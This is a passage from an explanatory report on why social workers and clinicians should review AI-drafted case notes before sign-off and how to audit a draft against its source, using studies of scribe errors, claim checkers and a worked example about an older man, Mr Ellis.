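The study used short texts from one council and small versions of models that are now two years old. The most popular products may use neither Gemma nor Llama 3. Rickman acknowledges that a good result on one kind of text does not guarantee a good result on another, and cites researchers who found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia content. The study also did not test whether staff who read the summaries would give women less care. Rickman thinks they might, because managers use such records to judge how urgent a case is, and considers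 it optimistic to expect a later visit in person to fully correct the first impression.

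## The argument for mandatory review before sign-off

Since reviewers miss so many errors, a council might reasonably ask whether it should spend staff time on checking every draft. Official bodies tend to assume that it should. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) lists "timely review of all AI summaries" among the ways to manage a medical scribe's risks, and the councils in the Ada Lovelace study already hold social workers responsible for checking. The argument behind such rules has five premises:

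1. AI drafts contain unsupported statements often enough to matter.
2. A false entry in a case record can do serious and lasting harm.
3. The worker who was present can recognise errors that others cannot.
4. Correction is safer before sign-off than after it, because other people act on the record.
5. If workers can choose whether to review, some will and others won't.

If all five are true, an organisation that uses these tools should require a worker who was present to review every draft before signing it off.

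### Premise 1: Drafts contain unsupported statements often enough to matter

A recent medical audit supports this premise. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. They counted an error only if AI models had tried and failed to refute it. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

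The 31.3% figure includes omissions as well as unsupported statements, and it depends heavily on how strict the checker is. In a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% under the most lenient standard to 97% under the strictest.

But notes written by people contain errors too. A social worker writing for BASW remembers leaving visits with a "half-legible notebook" and trying to recall the details in bed. When Nesta, a British innovation charity, organised public discussions about Magic Notes, groups that included current users of social care were more likely to question the accuracy of manual notes. Kevin Johnson, a paediatrician and informatics specialist at the University of Pennsylvania Health System, told KFF Health News that studies generally find AI notes at least as good as traditional ones. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's study that found hallucinations in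 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of the notes doctors wrote about the same appointments.

If doctors' notes are that unreliable, somebody should check them too, but this doesn't justify leaving AI drafts unchecked. A worker who wrongly writes that Mr Ellis has fallen twice at least believes it, and could probably explain where she got the idea. If a model writes the same sentence and she signs it unread, the record contains a claim that nobody believed. Readers treat a signed note as a professional's account of what she saw and heard, but a draft she signed without reading isn't one, however accurate the tool is on average.

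*Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (Cockburn, 2026), a report for Australia's ABC News, quotes Sean Stevens, a GP in Perth who advises a scribe company. He thinks doctors must still check every transcript, although he used to correct several things in each one and now makes about one correction in every third or fourth. At that rate, a worker who signed ten notes a week would still make about three corrections, and Stevens can count only the errors he notices. Better tools could still make errors so rare that review would no longer be worth the time.

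### Premise 2: A false entry can do serious and lasting harm

Cockburn's report is mainly about Rebecca Green, who agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe at their first appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, Green read the letter the urologist had sent to her GP. According to the letter, she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, and this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green says she has never taken mushrooms.

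Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that she feared a mention of illegal drugs in an official document could affect her case. There is no report that it did. After Green complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but she could not establish how the mushrooms got into it. She thought it was a dictation or transcription error, so the mushrooms may have been misheard rather than invented.

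The false detail had already become part of a medical explanation. A GP who believed mushrooms had caused the bleeding would have less reason to look for another cause.

In social care, a small error can decide whether somebody gets help. Mr Ellis's daughter brings him a cooked dinner on Sundays. If the draft records a dinner every day, a manager may conclude that he needs no help with meals. CASCAIDr warns that biased emphasis in AI-written records can affect whether people meet the threshold for help, as well as court decisions and people's ability to challenge what is in their file.

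MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* describes a patient who was claiming short-term disability and medical leave. The patient wrote that "obvious errors" in the notes were "creating so many hurdles". Other clinicians had copied the errors into later notes. This is one patient's account, and nobody seems to have counted how often errors in AI drafts affect claims.

Courts rely on records because they hear cases months or years after the events, when witnesses remember little. *Is AI A OK*, an Australian article about GPs' legal position, calls medical records valuable evidence for both prosecuting and defending claims against doctors. In a child protection case, a false sentence about a mother could count against her. It could also hurt the child, because if the mother's lawyer shows that the social worker signed a false statement, the court may doubt the worker's accurate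 statements about danger at home.

#### How a false entry spreads

Other people may act on a false entry before anyone corrects it. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a patient was invited to a diabetes screening appointment because of diagnoses an AI tool had made up.

Software can pass errors on too. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models wrote notes. For each admission, a language model reworded a passage from a doctor's or nurse's note. It then wrote a second version that also mentioned a diagnosis found nowhere in the record, as a possibility that nobody had ruled out. Another model summarised the hospital stay twice, using the full record with a different version of the passage each time. The researchers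 counted the planted diagnosis as having spread if it appeared only in the summary of the record that mentioned it.

The main model tested repeated 24.6% of the planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across five other models, the rates ran from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. When the models repeated a diagnosis, they nearly always kept it as a possibility rather than stating it as confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those measures would have missed the problem.

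The two models whose summaries scored highest for accuracy also passed on the most planted diagnoses. That makes sense, because the researchers had told the models to write only from the notes and to preserve any uncertainty in them. A model that follows these instructions well will repeat a false possibility because it cannot check whether it is true. Better summarising software is therefore unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

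Most planted diagnoses did not reach the next summary, but they stayed in the original note, so a later summary could still repeat them. If each new summary has an independent 20% chance of repeating a false entry, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the next five will contain it.

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when AI-written summaries accumulate in a record. When these summaries made up half the record, the next summary scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the record was padded with the same amount of copied human text. Summaries from two runs of the same model typically differ by about twice that much. AI rewording of human notes had almost no effect, so the problem seems to be the content of the AI summaries.

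The experiment has limits. The researchers planted the errors themselves, tested only one round of copying, and used none of the leading commercial models. About 95% of the planted diagnoses used the exact title from an official coding list, which is not how clinicians usually write. A doctor on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and thought only 14 of the planted diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 had spread, and he thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Because the researchers chose the 24 pairs so that half would show spreading, seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often such diagnoses spread.

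Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with social care records. Its results are relevant to social care because products such as Therap's already summarise existing case notes.

#### Most errors are trivial

Some errors, such as a misspelt street name, are harmless, and about half of the GPs in the UK survey called the errors in their drafts minor or insignificant. According to Mondaq, officials in Ontario say they have had no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 doctors there who use AI scribes.

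The Ontario figure is weak evidence of safety because people can report a harm only after noticing the false entry, connecting it to what went wrong and tracing it to the tool. Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told Cockburn that patients often discover errors by chance and then struggle to find their source. However, the published cases of harm are few, and most involve distress, delay or an unnecessary appointment. There seems to be no documented case of a parent losing custody of a child because of an AI-drafted false entry.

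The premise is only that a false entry can do serious harm, and the evidence is good enough to support that. The fact that most errors are trivial does little to weaken the case for review, because a worker can't tell which errors are serious until she has read the draft and found them.

### Premise 3: The worker who was present can recognise errors that others cannot

Suppose Mr Ellis laughs and says, "My daughter will be the death of me," and the draft reads, "Mr Ellis fears that his daughter may harm him." A manager with the transcript or an automated check might pass this sentence, because his words give it some support. But the worker heard him laugh, and she also knows what he said in the hallway after she stopped recording and what was in the fridge.

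But reviewers often miss errors. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Automatic checks are also improving. Fox and colleagues cite a test on hospital summaries in which an AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. If a program finds more errors than a tired social worker does, her review may seem unnecessary.

A worker's review may still help after a program has checked the draft, because the two may find different errors. If the program catches 80% of errors and the worker catches half of the rest, only 10% remain. The benefit would be smaller if the worker relaxed because she knew a program had already checked the draft. Her review also depends on her memory of the visit. If she opens the draft three weeks later, she has lost most of her advantage over a manager, so the review needs to happen soon after the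 visit.

The people a record describes can also catch errors. Green found the mushrooms herself, and Digital Trends reports that patients in the Healthwatch England cases were catching serious errors. Social care users in Nesta's discussions wanted to help review Magic Notes summaries. Their review would usefully add to the worker's, but can't replace it. Somebody with advanced dementia may be unable to check a draft, and a worker who suspects a daughter of abusing her parent can't safely post the draft to the house they share.

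So the premise is true but weaker than it sounds. The worker can recognise errors that others can't, but she will still overlook many of them.

### Premise 4: Correction is safer before sign-off than after

Before sign-off, a worker can correct a false statement by deleting one sentence in one document. Afterwards, the worker may also have to find everyone who has read or copied it. Mr Ellis's assessment might go to an occupational therapist, a hospital and a housing officer within a week, and each of them would keep a copy. Green's urologist corrected her letter only after the GP had received it. In the case MDLinx describes, the errors were also in other clinicians' notes, where whoever wrote the first note couldn't simply delete them.

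A manager who samples one in 20 signed notes does a twentieth of the work of checking them all. But even if she finds every error in her sample, she removes about 5% of the errors at most, because the other notes go unchecked. Sampling is still useful for measuring how many errors get past the workers who signed the notes.

Waiting for review can also cause harm. If a child is in danger tonight, the worker should not delay a referral until she has checked an hour of transcript. She can call the police or write the urgent facts herself in a few lines, and review the full note later. This exception is only for emergencies, and most case notes can wait until the end of the day.

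### Premise 5: Left to choice, review is uneven

Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study skimmed a draft for two minutes, while others spent hours on it. Deveny told Cockburn there was evidence that people check carefully for the first few weeks and then stop because they assume the tool is right. If so, workers who can choose whether to review drafts will probably stop once they trust the tool.

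The social workers in the study already had a duty to check, which is a problem for this premise. Their practice was still uneven, so a council can't expect a rule alone to make it consistent.

A duty to review could even make things worse. CASCAIDr points out that review takes up scarce staff time, so overloaded workers will predictably skim. If the software makes them tick a box to confirm they have reviewed the draft, every note will carry a tick, including the ones nobody read. A manager will see a review rate of 100% and may stop worrying. When something goes wrong, the council and the supplier can point to the tick and blame the worker.

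The objection is right about a duty that falls only on the worker. If the employer also has a duty to provide time for review, the worker can refuse a fifth visit because she has four drafts to check. Without a rule, she would find it hard to justify refusing, since review is easy to cut and nobody notices when it is missing. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, wants suppliers, medical practices and clinicians to share accountability for AI scribes. The same approach would suit social care, because the worker doesn't choose the tool or set her own caseload.

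### How carers judged unchecked notes

Another reason to review drafts, however many errors the reviewer finds, is that people may consider a decision about their care unfair if nobody has checked the notes behind it. Meers and colleagues tested this in a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, 25 of whom they excluded for failing an attention check.

Everyone read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during a home assessment with a social worker. The researchers then assigned each participant at random to one of three versions:

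- The social worker typed notes during the conversation, reviewed them afterwards and used them to decide what Alex needed.
- The social worker recorded the conversation, and an AI tool summarised it. She checked the summary, corrected it where necessary and used it to make the decision.
- The social worker used the same tool, but based her decision on the summary without checking it against the recording.

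Participants rated nine statements about how fair the process was. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed, so a negative number means more people disagreed than agreed.

| Statement about the process | Manual notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed Alex to express themselves | 72.7 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
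| Kept Alex's information private | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 56.8 | 44.7 | −4.1 |
| Gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| Collected only the minimum information | 18.4 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Was impartial | 48.8 | 45.0 | 10.7 |

Unchecked AI notes scored significantly lower than checked ones on every measure except collecting the minimum information. The largest drop was 61 points, for transparency.

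Checked AI notes scored higher than manual notes on two measures, enough information and transparency, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the five-point scale behind these percentages, the averages were 3.69 against 3.66 for information and 3.65 against 3.63 for transparency. Manual notes scored significantly higher on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting the minimum information, so review did not remove all of the carers' objections to the tool.

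Carers gave the unchecked AI version lower scores even for privacy, although both AI versions used the same recording and software. They may have formed a general opinion of a social worker who doesn't check her notes, and let it affect every answer. Each of the nine scores would then be less informative, but the overall result would not be weaker.

The experiment measured reactions to a description in which the worker checked the summary properly, so it can't show whether a real check would have made the notes more accurate. A council that promised review while its staff only skimmed the summaries could presumably earn the same approval. The participants came from an online panel, and the researchers don't claim that the sample represents all carers. About half cared for somebody who had been through a needs assessment. In the comments, even the most enthusiastic participants did not want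 to remove the human check, and some of the more cautious ones wanted the person assessed to receive a copy of the summary and be able to correct it.

### Alternatives to reviewing everything

Reviewing every draft with equal care takes a lot of time. An organisation could instead vary the depth of review by risk, or check only a sample after sign-off. To compare these options with a made-up example, suppose 1,000 drafts contain 600 false statements, spread evenly. That total is roughly what the sentence count by Pimenta and colleagues implies for notes of 40 sentences. A court, a safeguarding team or an eligibility panel will use 200 of the drafts. A careful check takes 20 minutes and removes 80% of the false statements, while a quick one takes five minutes and removes 30%.

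| Approach | Staff hours | False statements left in all 1,000 drafts | Left in the 200 high-risk drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 600 | 120 |
| Quick check of every draft | 83 | 420 | 84 |
| Careful check of every draft | 333 | 120 | 24 |
| Careful check of the 200, nothing else | 67 | 504 | 24 |
| Careful check of the 200, quick check of the rest | 133 | 360 | 24 |
| Careful check of a random 5% after sign-off | 17 | 576 | 115 |

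On these assumptions, carefully checking the 200 high-risk drafts and quickly checking the rest protects those 200 as well as carefully checking everything, and takes 40% of the time. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) describes a meeting where one participant argued for this kind of approach in Canadian healthcare, with oversight matched to each tool's risk so that it doesn't simply add to clinicians' burden. The participants as a whole still considered human review a necessary safeguard.

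The weak point of risk-based review is that somebody has to know in advance which drafts are high-risk, and the draft itself is a poor guide. If the tool leaves out Mr Ellis's remark that his daughter keeps his bank card, the omission will make the note look routine. Notes can also become more important later. A short record of a phone call may end up in a court bundle two years afterwards, when nobody can remember the call. It is therefore safer to grade drafts by document type and what the worker knows about the case, and to give every draft at least a quick check.

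Automatic checking alone would take less staff time than any human review, but it has gaps that a better program can't close. A program that has only the transcript can't check what the speech recogniser invented or what the worker saw. Somebody also has to decide how strict the program should be. When Fox and colleagues told an AI model to dismiss any suspected error it could reasonably defend, the model upheld 9.3% of the suspected errors. With a more lenient instruction, the same model upheld 79.0%. If a council relied on such a program, whoever wrote the instruction would decide which errors reach the record.

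A ban for statutory documents is the most cautious option. Some English and Scottish councils already have one, and the Australian state of Victoria barred its child protection staff from tools such as ChatGPT. The Ada Lovelace researchers have asked for something milder, which Social Work Today describes as clear guidance for using AI in statutory processes. A ban stops a model from adding invented content directly to the document, but the worker then has to rely on handwritten notes and memory, which bring their own errors. A false statement can still reach the judge if AI tools drafted the visit notes in the case file, because a social worker who writes a court report by hand will draw on that file. A council that imposes a ban therefore still needs its staff to review the notes that feed the banned documents.

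### The version of the conclusion that survives

The argument supports a rule that a worker who was present at the conversation should check every draft soon afterwards and before sign-off, except where an emergency makes waiting dangerous. In a routine note, she can focus on statements somebody might act on, such as those about risk, health, drug use, consent and plans, and ask what is missing. In a document for a court, a safeguarding decision or an eligibility decision, she should compare every sentence with the source. Her employer has to give her time to do this, and should sample signed notes to find out what reviewers miss.

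The argument for mandatory review does not show that review makes a tool safe. If sampling shows that too many false statements survive review, the employer needs a better tool or should stop using its current one.

Review takes time, and for short notes it may use up all the time that AI drafting saves. The Ministry of Justice's estimate is based on the assumption that Justice Transcribe saves a probation officer ten minutes per meeting. If checking the draft properly also takes ten minutes, the officer saves no time, and if it takes fifteen, she would be better off writing the note herself.

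## How to audit a draft against its source

To audit a draft, a reviewer compares each statement with its source, then looks for anything important the draft leaves out. A high-risk document needs all seven steps below, but a routine note needs them only for statements someone might act on.

1. Before opening the draft, write down the main facts, risks and agreed actions.
2. Split the draft into single claims.
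3. Label each claim as heard, seen, inferred, from earlier records, or no source.
4. Check names, dates, numbers, negations and speakers.
5. Check every negative finding and every statement about procedure.
6. Read from the source to the draft to find omissions.
7. Correct the claim, delete it or mark the subject "not discussed", and log the error.

Nobody seems to have tested the procedure as a whole. Experiments with clinicians or software support some steps, and the others are based on suppliers' advice or common sense.

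### Before opening the draft

The worker should write her list straight after the visit, because reading the draft first could alter what she remembers. The list also preserves what she saw. If Mr Ellis's social worker noticed a bed in his front room and an almost empty fridge but mentioned neither aloud, neither will be in the recording, and checking the draft against the transcript won't reveal that the draft omits them.

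System C, which sells social care software, tells staff to check AI summaries for missing details about body language and the home. It gives no test results, and no experiment seems to have shown that social workers find more errors if they list the facts first. The best evidence is indirect and comes from automatic checkers, which find more omissions when they make such a list.

### Splitting and labelling the claims

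A sentence can be only partly correct. "Mr Ellis is forgetful and repeats questions" contains two claims, and a worker who remembers hearing one of them may accept both.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for splitting sentences into single claims. In the study, 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records, with three judging each statement. Agreement among them was 88.5% for single claims and 84.7% for whole sentences when a language model had written the summary, and 73.3% and 66.6% when a clinician had written it. Splitting seems to make verdicts more consistent, but the study didn't test whether it helps people find more errors.

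Checking claim by claim is also slow. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. A worker who was at the visit should be faster, because she doesn't have to search a hospital file.

The labels are a practical device with no experiment behind them. Their purpose is to tell the worker where to look:

- **Heard:** She finds the words in the recording and notes who said them.
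- **Seen:** She checks her list.
- **From earlier records:** She finds the document and adds its date.
- **Inferred:** The claim goes beyond what anyone said or saw, so she decides whether it is her own view and whether she can give reasons.
- **No source:** She takes the claim out, however likely it seems.

A visual observation in the note of a phone call is a warning sign. In Fox and colleagues' audit of three medical scribes, one clinician said during a phone consultation that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The equivalent in social care would be a phone call note that describes the home as clean and tidy.

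The worker should also check that each claim is no more or less certain than the source. Liu and colleagues set their automatic checker to treat a claim as contradicted if it stated as fact something the source only raised as a possibility, and to reject a claim that hedged something the source stated outright. This is a good rule for people too, so "He might have left the gas on" should not become "He leaves the gas on".

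### Details that often go wrong

Names, dates, numbers, negations and speakers deserve a separate check because they are easy to get wrong and hard to notice. The scribe audit contains examples of each:

- One patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug.
- A patient said his pain had started "yesterday", and the note gave a calendar date.
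- A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose.
- A patient had inflamed knees, and the note recorded that the patient denied any swelling.
- A patient's grandmother had had cancer, and the note said it was the patient's mother.

Negations were also common in the sentence count by Pimenta and colleagues, where they made up 56 of the 191 hallucinations.

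The audit may overstate the problem with names and dates, because Fox and colleagues gave the products no patient record. A tool that takes the name from the case file has to guess less. Excluding invented identities and dates lowered the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Reviewers should check verbs just as carefully. Some notes recorded a planned test as already done, and one listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. In another consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace. Notes from two of the products recorded the thumb splint as fitted. A social worker should therefore look closely at phrases like "referral made", because she may only have promised to make the referral, or suggested it and then dropped the idea.

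### Negative findings and procedure

If a draft contains "denied suicidal thoughts", the worker should find both the question and the answer in the source. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) describes an automatic checker for medical notes that follows a similar rule. It accepts a negative finding only if the patient or clinician explicitly denied the problem in the conversation.

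The worker has to read the whole exchange in the transcript, because a keyword match doesn't show that the draft is right. In the scribe audit, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that advice as given in the current consultation. A search for "aspirin" would have found the right part of the conversation, and a hurried reviewer might have stopped there. The same could happen with "complaints" or "consent" in a social care record.

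The checker in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* always accepts "not documented" because the phrase records a gap and makes no claim about the patient. This is sensible for catching inventions, but it lets false gaps through. If Mr Ellis had talked about his drinking and the draft said "not discussed", this checker would accept the entry.

### From the source back to the draft

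To find false gaps and other omissions, the worker has to start from the source. In Pimenta and colleagues' study, two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript, then went through the transcript to check that the note contained everything clinically relevant. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

A social worker rarely has two colleagues to spare. She can start with her own list, ticking off each item she finds in the draft, then check the transcript for risks, the person's wishes, disagreements and promises. She will still miss some omissions. In a preliminary study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, clinicians reviewing AI summaries without help found 50.4% of the omissions.

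The last step is to fix the draft and log what was wrong. The log should keep the tool's original wording, because the corrected note no longer shows the error. It should also record the type of error and whether the error could have changed a decision.

### Mr Ellis's note, audited

The draft about Mr Ellis contains 12 claims. The two about meals match what he said, and the table covers the other ten.

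| Claim in the draft | Label | Verdict | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| He cannot manage the stairs. | Heard (Mr Ellis) | Supported | None |
| He sleeps downstairs. | Heard (Mr Ellis) and seen | Supported | None |
| He takes his tablets daily. | Heard (Mr Ellis) | Wrong: he said "most days" | "He says he takes his tablets most days." |
| One type makes him dizzy. | Heard (Mr Ellis) | Supported but vague | "He says the white tablets make him dizzy." |
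| He is forgetful. | Heard (daughter) | Her opinion, stated as fact | "His daughter says he forgets things." |
| He repeats questions. | Inferred | Disputed | "She says he rang her twice on Tuesday with the same question. He says he was worried about the cat." |
| No concerns about alcohol. | No source | Unsupported | "Not discussed." |
| No safeguarding concerns identified. | No source | Unsupported | "Not discussed. His daughter was present throughout." |
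| He consents to the sharing of his information with relevant agencies. | No source | Unsupported | "Not discussed, except that he agreed I could ask an occupational therapist about a stair rail." |
| Refer to occupational therapy for a second stair rail. | Heard (worker) | Overstated: she offered to ask about one | "I will ask an occupational therapist about a second stair rail." |

None of the claims has the label "from earlier records", because the tool had only the recording.

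Two competent reviewers could disagree about "He repeats questions". One might accept it because his daughter cited two calls with the same question as an example of his forgetting things. The other might object that two calls on one day don't establish a habit, and that a man worried about his cat may ring twice without having forgotten anything. The phrase also sounds like a symptom of dementia. The lenient judge in *Beyond Literal Summarization* might well accept the phrase, and the strict judge might well reject it.

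Such disagreements are normal. In the study by Chung and colleagues, agreement fell to about a third when at least one of the three clinicians judged a claim unsupported. The worker can replace the inference with what each person said. Both reviewers could accept that wording, so she doesn't have to decide which of them is right. If she thinks his memory is failing, she can add that as her own view, with her reasons.

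Reading from the source to the draft reveals two omissions. The draft leaves out Mr Ellis's explanation about the cat, which the correction restores. It also leaves out the fridge, which is only on the worker's list. She should add that the fridge was almost empty, because this makes a diet of toast more worrying.

After the audit, she also has to raise the subjects that nobody discussed, and get Mr Ellis's agreement before she sends his details to the occupational therapist. She might also ask whether the dizziness has ever made him fall.

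### When there is no recording

Sometimes the organisation has deleted the recording by the time the worker opens the draft. If it kept the transcript, she can still do most of the audit, but she can't tell whether the speech recogniser misheard or invented something, so she should be wary of any detail in the transcript that surprises her. If the transcript has also been deleted, she can check the draft only against her list and her memory.

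In either case, she can phone the person to confirm facts that somebody might act on, such as a medicine or the number of falls. If she can't confirm a detail, she should delete it or mark it as uncertain. She should also record in the note what she checked it against, so that a later reader doesn't assume she replayed the recording.

When a worker dictates her notes after the visit, the draft may match her dictation perfectly and still be wrong because she misremembered. She needs to check the draft against the dictation, and the dictation against anything she wrote down during the visit. It helps to make the list first and dictate from it. She can also dictate what a recording of the visit would have missed, such as the empty fridge or that nobody mentioned alcohol. The note should state that she dictated it from memory and how long after the visit she did so.

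If the worker is ill or has left, a colleague or manager may have to sign. That person can check the "heard" claims against the recording but can't vouch for anything the worker saw or concluded. Ideally, they should ask the worker to confirm those claims. If she can't be reached, the person signing should delete the observations that nothing else supports. They should also write that they checked the note against the recording and were not at the visit.

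No experiment seems to cover any of these situations, so this advice rests on reasoning alone.

### Links from the draft to the transcript

Some software links each statement in a summary to the part of the source that supports it. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a version for medical notes. A language model writes the summary, splits it into claims, and matches each claim to a passage in the source. When the reader points at a claim, the software highlights the matching passage. A false claim may have no link, or may link to a passage that contradicts it.

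Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, answered questions about medical notes with and without the links. The AI summaries of these notes contained real hallucinations. Without links, participants got five of 40 answers right (12.5%). With links, they got 28 of 40 right (70%) and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. They were no more confident with the links, although they did much better.

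An audit is harder than this test. Each question directed participants to a subject on which the summary and the source disagreed, but a worker with a new draft doesn't know where the errors are. The source notes were only around 300 words long, while an hour's conversation is about 30 times that length. A longer source could make links more useful, because searching it takes longer, but it also gives the model more chances to pick the wrong passage.

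The links can be wrong because the model adds them after writing the summary. Each link points to a passage that seems to match, which may not be the one the model used. When doctors checked 159 links, 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning and 12 were wrong. The researchers warn that a wrong link could make a claim look better supported than it is. A worker who sees that every sentence has a link may stop clicking on them.

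Following the links in a draft also won't reveal omissions, because omitted material has no sentence in the draft to link from. The prototype partly solves this by letting the reader highlight every source passage that has a link, then look for omissions in the rest. For a home visit, most of the unhighlighted text will be small talk, but it might also include the remark about the bank card.

### Automatic claim checkers

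A claim checker does part of the audit automatically. VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built, splits a text into claims and searches the patient's records for the facts most relevant to each. A language model then classifies each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. In its best set-up, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final verdicts 92.7% of the time. That is higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, but it covers all the claims, including the many that were easy to confirm. The clinicians disagreed most about the unsupported claims, which matter most in an audit.

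Bedi and colleagues built a checker that lets an organisation choose how much risk of missed hallucinations to accept. A language model scores each sentence of the summary five times for how well the source supports it, and the software flags sentences that score below a cut-off, which the organisation sets beforehand using its own examples. The researchers aimed for the software to miss a hallucinated sentence in no more than 15% of documents. On 46 documents that clinicians had also checked, it flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated.

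Many of the software's flags are false alarms. On notes of conversations between doctors and patients, it flagged an average of 3.7 sentences per note. Each note had about 27 sentences, of which about 1.2 (4.4%) were hallucinated according to the reference labels. The software caught 87.5% of these, so about one flag in three or four marked a real hallucination by that standard (27 × 0.044 × 0.875 ≈ 1.0 out of 3.7). Checking four sentences is much quicker than checking 27, but after enough false alarms, a worker may start to dismiss the flags.

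The 15% target is also an average over all documents. The researchers point out that it does not hold for every subgroup, so a council could meet the target overall while the checker missed far more errors for people with speech difficulties.

#### Why checkers miss omissions

AI checkers are much worse at finding what a draft leaves out than what it adds or alters. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error, which was either a missing important fact or something added or altered. Eight versions of an AI checker scored the notes. They gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Random guessing would give 50%.

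A real reviewer doesn't have a perfect copy to compare the note against. When the checkers judged notes one at a time, the best version with a tolerable number of false alarms flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. That small difference makes it almost useless. According to the researchers, this is because a missing fact leaves no words in the note for the model to examine.

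Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. One version caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. These are large improvements, but the second version still missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. Both versions also performed poorly when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared under another heading.

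When Pimenta and colleagues made a model extract facts from the transcript before writing the note, it produced 25 major hallucinations, compared with four under an ordinary structured prompt. A council should not assume that listing facts will improve drafting just because it improves checking.

People don't seem to share the checkers' weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both. In Bedi and colleagues' preliminary study, clinicians found 60.3% of omissions when the software highlighted likely ones, up from 50.4% without highlighting, and their reviews took no longer. It would be sensible to let a checker look for added and altered statements while the worker spends more of her time on omissions.

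#### What no checker can see

None of these experiments used social care records, and in all of them the researchers tested tools they had built themselves. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, citing their earlier work, that hallucination detectors designed for general text fail on clinical text. A detector designed for clinical text could likewise fail on a child protection file. A council that wants to use a detector should first try it on drafts its own staff have audited. Bedi and colleagues needed at least 19 examples to set the cut-off for omissions at their chosen level of risk.

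Even an accurate checker can only use the source it receives. When Mr Ellis's social worker adds to her note that the fridge was empty, a checker that has only the transcript should flag the sentence as unsupported. She should keep the sentence, because she saw the fridge herself.

A checker can also pass a false statement when the transcript is wrong. If the speech recogniser had turned Mr Ellis's "most days" into "Mondays", the draft might say he takes his tablets on Mondays. Both a link and a claim checker would confirm this, and his doctor might conclude he was missing six days' tablets a week. The worker could find the error by playing those few seconds of the recording.

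## Building review into the workflow

A worker can audit a draft properly only if she has time and still has the source to check it against. Both depend on her employer, which sets her caseload, buys the software and decides how long to keep recordings.

Much of the public evidence on software controls comes from American policing. Axon, a police technology company, sells Draft One, which writes police reports from body camera audio. Police work differs from human services, but in both, a model turns a recorded conversation into a record that courts rely on. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) sets out the American Civil Liberties Union's objections to such tools. EFF, an American digital rights group, examined Axon's manuals and the records of police departments that use Draft One. Both groups oppose AI-drafted police reports, so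 they had a reason to look for faults, but many of their details come from Axon's own staff and documents.

### Blocking unreviewed drafts

A block keeps a draft out of the official record until a named worker accepts it. In Dumfries and Galloway, Magic Notes is not connected to the council's case management system, so its notes get in only if somebody copies them across. Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that he would refuse to use the tool if it could file notes itself. Oliver Bruff said some other councils were thinking about automating the transfer.

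A worker can copy and paste a note in seconds without reading it, so a block shows only that she did something before filing. Blocks can also fail, and EFF reports that a bug in Draft One let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports at least three times. A council could check for such bugs by trying to file an untouched draft after every software update.

### Gaps that the worker must fill

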